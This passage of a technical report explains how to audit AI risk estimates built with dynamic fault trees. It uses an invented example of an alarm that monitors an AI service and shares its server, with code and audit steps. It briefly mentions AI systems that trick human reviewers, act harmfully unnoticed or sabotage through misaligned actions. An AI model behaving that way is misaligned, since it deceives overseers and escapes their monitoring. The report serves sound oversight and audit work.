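The structures that fault tree programs calculate differently could easily occur in a model of an AI system, for example where an alarm monitors a service that can disable the alarm. But no published AI risk figure appears to rest on a dynamic fault tree so far. The quantitative AI risk models published in 2025 and 2026 use other methods.

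### Current models of AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It lists fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks among the possible structures for a model, but not dynamic fault trees, and it reports no consensus on which structure suits which risk. Most current models are static and show one likely attack against a fixed defence, although real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues think adding time to the models is feasible, but this would require estimating many more numbers.

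*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one of the models. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as an expert would.

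The steps of an attack combine much as they would in a static fault tree. Every stage has to succeed, and a stage may require all of several techniques (AND) or any one of them (OR). The stages don't have to appear in the order the attacker carries them out, so the models don't need priority-AND gates, and the rules for those gates can't affect the results.

A third way of combining techniques, called CHOICE, lets the attacker try only one. The result depends on which technique the attacker picks, much as the result of a race for a spare depends on which component gets it. If two independent techniques succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, an OR gives 0.68, while a CHOICE gives anything from 0.2 to 0.6. An auditor should ask what the model assumes about the attacker's decision.

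Murray and colleagues link to a sample of their baseline models and promise to release the prompts, code and experts' reasons separately. They describe the sampling without giving the number of samples or the software. Their error bars cover the middle half of the sampled values and mainly reflect the experts' uncertainty, so more samples wouldn't make them much narrower. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

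The other leading proposal that Jackson and colleagues discuss uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. Standard Bayesian networks have no loops, so they can't directly represent an attacker and a defender who respond to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a workbook on its project website that guides assessors from hazards to harms and combines the results in a report card. According to Jackson and colleagues, it places risks in bands and documents the assumptions and uncertainty behind them. Bands make small numerical errors irrelevant, but 0.0175 and 0.3935 would probably still fall into different bands.

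Other work is closer to the first stage of building a fault tree, which is to list what can go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of training that rewards an AI system for tricking its human reviewers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links each type of failure to its causes, warning signs and possible controls. Lists like these could supply the basic events of a tree, but someone would still have to decide how the events combine and whether their order matters.

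### What the EU and AI companies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the text in the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm using methods that are at least state of the art. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify which methods qualify. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

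The code requires tests of an AI model's abilities to be reproducible, which developers can show by, for example, giving the EU's AI Office the data and code. It doesn't require risk estimates to be reproducible, but developers must report the results of their risk modelling, explain their assumptions about how the AI model will be used, and keep a record of key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it. An official could reasonably use these provisions to request a tree file and the tool's settings, although the code doesn't specifically list either.

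Even so, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the code's risk modelling and estimation as a major advance over current practice, in which companies often overlook risk modelling.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to evaluating how likely severe harms are, but its thresholds for action depend on what a model can do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions is "very low, but not fully negligible". An auditor can question the reasoning behind such a statement but has no calculation to rerun.

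If a future risk report contained a figure from a fault tree program, an external review would be a natural place to check it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has already reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and expected the company to revise the public version in line with the review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

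### An invented example: the alarm and the service

Suppose a company runs an AI service that can develop a fault and start acting harmfully. An alarm monitors the service and alerts the staff, but it runs on the same server, so a service fault also disables it. The company defines an incident as unnoticed if the alarm fails before the service or together with it, and it wants the probability of an unnoticed incident to stay below 5% a year. The limit and the failure rates are invented.

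The alarm fails by itself at a rate of 0.1 per year and the service at 0.5. An engineer might write:

```
toplevel "Unnoticed";
"Unnoticed" pand "NoAlarm" "Service";
"NoAlarm" or "Alarm" "Service";
"Alarm" lambda=0.1 dorm=1.0;
"Service" lambda=0.5 dorm=1.0;
```

This is Katoen's two-component tree with different names. DFTCalc gave 0.0175 for it and Storm gave 0.3935. DFTCalc's figure is well below the company's limit, while Storm's is almost eight times the limit.

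By the company's own definition, the right answer is 0.3935, the probability of a service fault within the year. When the service fails first, it takes the alarm down at the same moment and nobody gets a warning. This counts as failing together, so every service fault goes unnoticed.

The lower figure would be right for a different alarm, such as one on a separate server that alerts the staff when the service goes silent. There are also cases in between. Suppose the alarm manages to send a last message in a share q of the service faults that would otherwise disable it first. The probability of an unnoticed incident is then

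0.0175 + (1 − q) · 0.3760

The risk figure stays below 5% only if the message gets out at least 91.4% of the time. The company could test this by deliberately causing service faults. If the message got out in all of 34 independent tests, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 91.4%, as long as the test faults resemble real ones.

### The audit in eight steps

The auditor should be independent of whoever built the model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that the same organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. The steps below use the alarm as an example, but they apply to any figure from a dynamic fault tree.

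1. Obtain the tree file, the tool's version and its settings, and reproduce the figure. The settings include the mission time, the error bound, any simplification of the tree, and whether the program returned the lowest or the highest value. If the auditor gets a different number, the published figure probably came from another file, version or setting, and it makes little sense to continue before finding out which. If the number matches, the auditor knows how the company got it, but not yet whether it is right.

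The mission time needs particular care. Over one month, the alarm tree gives 0.041 or 0.00017, depending on how the program treats simultaneous failures. Both figures would meet a 5% limit, so a company that compared a monthly figure with an annual limit would miss the problem.

Some companies may refuse to release their failure rates. Workshop participants suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive. An auditor can check the gate rules with the structure alone. If the auditor sets both rates in the alarm tree to 1, the different rules still give clearly different results, 0.632 and 0.200.

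2. Search the tree for simultaneous failures and shared spares. The search suggested earlier for the benchmark files works here too. In the alarm tree, it would find the service on both sides of the priority-AND gate. If it finds nothing, differences in the gate rules are an unlikely explanation for a gap between tools.

A search of the file can't find a dependency that the engineer left out. If the engineer forgot that the alarm and the service share a server, the file would contain a plain priority-AND gate over two independent components. Every tool would return 0.0175, and their agreement would be misleading. The auditor therefore also needs a diagram of the real system and should ask what else stops working when the service does, including anything that shares its power, network or login credentials.

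3. Run small trees with known answers through the same version of the tool. These four take only a few minutes, and the auditor should request both the minimum and the maximum wherever the tool offers them.

| Small tree | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND over an independent alarm and service | 0.0175 | The tool handles the basic gate correctly; any other value suggests a misread file or a bug |
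| The alarm tree above | 0.3935 or 0.0175 | Whether a failure that spreads through an OR gate counts as simultaneous |
| The same system with a functional dependency instead of the OR gate | 0.3935 or 0.0175 | Whether a failure that spreads through a dependency counts as simultaneous |
| The overheating machine with one spare battery | 0 to 0.264, or a single number | Whether the tool leaves a race open or settles it by a rule |

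If the second and third trees give different results, the tool's answer depends on how the engineer drew the system. Storm's published rules imply that its results will differ, so an auditor who finds a functional dependency in the company's file shouldn't rely on Storm's result for the OR version.

If only the company can run the tool, an auditor can still find out which rule it applies by requesting the figure again with the alarm's failure rate doubled. If the tool counts simultaneous failures, the result stays at 0.3935 because the alarm's own reliability makes no difference. Otherwise, the result rises from 0.0175 to 0.0339.

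4. Tighten the tolerance or increase the number of simulation runs. This shows whether a gap between two tools is numerical, provided that the tolerance is well below the result itself. For the alarm, even an error of 0.01 wouldn't move either answer across the 5% limit. The auditor can stop as soon as the remaining error is clearly smaller than the distance to the limit.

An auditor checking a model like those of Murray and colleagues should rerun the sampling with a new random seed and see how far the average moves. The published error bars don't measure that movement, because they would be about as wide even with perfect sampling.

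5. Solve the tree with a tool built on another method. DFTCalc and Storm are a suitable pair because each has its own translation, though their agreement can't rule out a shared mistake. If they disagree on the company's tree but agree on all the small ones, the auditor should look for a feature that the small trees lack, or for a line that one of the tools misreads.

For a tree as small as the alarm's, the auditor can write an independent check in a few lines of Python:

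```python
import random

runs = 100_000
unnoticed = 0
for _ in range(runs):
    alarm = random.expovariate(0.1)
    service = random.expovariate(0.5)
    alarm = min(alarm, service)   # a service fault disables the alarm
    if service <= 1 and alarm <= service:
        unnoticed += 1
print(unnoticed / runs)
```

The script draws a failure time for each component and counts the years in which the service fails and the alarm has failed earlier or fails at the same moment. It prints about 0.39. Replacing `alarm <= service` with `alarm < service` changes the result to about 0.017. Anyone writing the script must choose between the two symbols, but an engineer who uses the keyword `pand` in a Galileo file can overlook the choice.

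6. Compare the subtrees as well as the total. Suppose the alarm tree is part of a larger model, in which an unnoticed incident causes serious harm only if a separate safeguard also fails, with a probability of 0.01. Other causes of serious harm add up to 0.04. The total is then 0.0402 under one rule and 0.0438 under the other. Both are below 5%, and an auditor might put the gap down to rounding or sampling. But unnoticed incidents contribute about 0.4% of the total in the first case and 9% in the second, which matters to anyone using the model to decide where to spend money.

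If all the subtrees match but the totals don't, the error is more likely to be in how the tool combines the subtrees, for example when two of them share a component.

7. Report a range where a choice is open. If the highest value is below the limit, the company meets it however the choice turns out, and if the lowest value is above the limit, the company misses it. A range of 0.0175 to 0.3935 leaves the question undecided, so the company can't yet show that it meets the limit. The EU code requires a safety margin that takes uncertainty into account, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about thresholds may need upper-bound estimates. Both are reasons to use 0.3935 until someone has evidence for the lower value.

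An engineer can find out which model of the alarm is right by making the service fail and checking whether a warning arrives. Averaging the models' results, which gives 0.2055, would be a poor substitute for that test. Jackson and colleagues favour comparing several models and averaging their results when uncertainty is deep, as climate scientists do. This is reasonable when nobody can find out which model is right.

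8. Ask the modeller which reading is meant. This step comes last because the others show what to ask. The question should be about the system and not the software: "If a service fault takes the alarm down with it, do you count that incident as unnoticed?" If the answer is yes, the figure is 0.3935. If the modeller says no because the alarm sends a message first, the auditor should ask for evidence that it does. The modeller may also never have considered the case, and then the published figure was an accident of the tool.

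Once it is clear whether simultaneous failures count, the modeller can rewrite the tree so that its result no longer depends on the tool's rules. If they count, the top event is the service fault, and a tree with that single component gives 0.3935 in every tool. If they don't, a priority-AND gate over an independent alarm and service gives 0.0175 in every tool. The modeller can confirm that the ambiguity is gone by running the new file in both tools.

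### Do uncertain inputs make tool errors irrelevant?

Murray and colleagues provide good evidence that the inputs to an AI risk model are largely guesses, which is an obvious reason to doubt that the choice of tool matters much. For a ransomware attack on a small business, human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

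The simulated experts also caused problems. In two of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges and so lowered the average.

Most numerical error is trivial compared with uncertainty of this size. If a failure rate could be wrong by a factor of ten, reducing a solver's error from 1% to 0.1% is a waste of effort. An auditor with little time should skip most of the fourth step and spend the time on the inputs. The exceptions are large numerical errors, such as those caused by a solver that stops far too early or a simulator that misses the main route to failure.

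The objection is also fairly strong for the nine cyberattack models, which have no gates that depend on order. But the structure of a static model can matter as much as its inputs. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a success probability of 0.5. The attack succeeds with probability 0.031 if the steps are independent, but with probability 0.5, 16 times as high, if an AI system is either good enough for all five steps or for none. Jackson and colleagues consider the second pattern more realistic than full independence, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

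A tool's rules for interpreting a dynamic tree can change the result by a factor of 22, even when every input stays the same. The table compares this with the effect of changing either rate in the alarm example by a factor of ten.

| Alarm's failure rate | Service's failure rate | Simultaneous failures count | They don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3935 | 0.0175 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3935 | 0.0018 |
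| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3935 | 0.1345 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0488 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.9933 | 0.0188 |

The inputs also matter. If the service fails only a tenth as often as the company thinks, the company meets its limit under either rule. Under the rule that ignores simultaneous failures, an alarm three times less reliable than estimated would bring the result to 0.049, just below the limit.

However, a range that accounts for uncertainty about the inputs may not account for uncertainty about the rules. Suppose experts believe the alarm's failure rate is anywhere between 0.01 and 1. If the tool ignores simultaneous failures, the company would report a probability between 0.0018 and 0.1345, which excludes the correct answer of 0.3935. Asking more experts about the alarm's failure rate wouldn't help, since that rate has no effect on the correct answer.

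Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree about the expected damage and still agree on which measure would reduce it most, and they regard this as a good sign. With the alarm, the two rules disagree about both, so the difference matters even if the model is only used to rank improvements. Suppose the company can afford to halve either the alarm's failure rate or the service's. If simultaneous failures don't count, improving the alarm reduces the risk from 0.0175 to 0.0089 and improving the service reduces it to 0.0103, so the alarm is the slightly better investment. If they do count, improving the service reduces the risk from 0.3935 to 0.2212, while improving the alarm doesn't reduce it at all.
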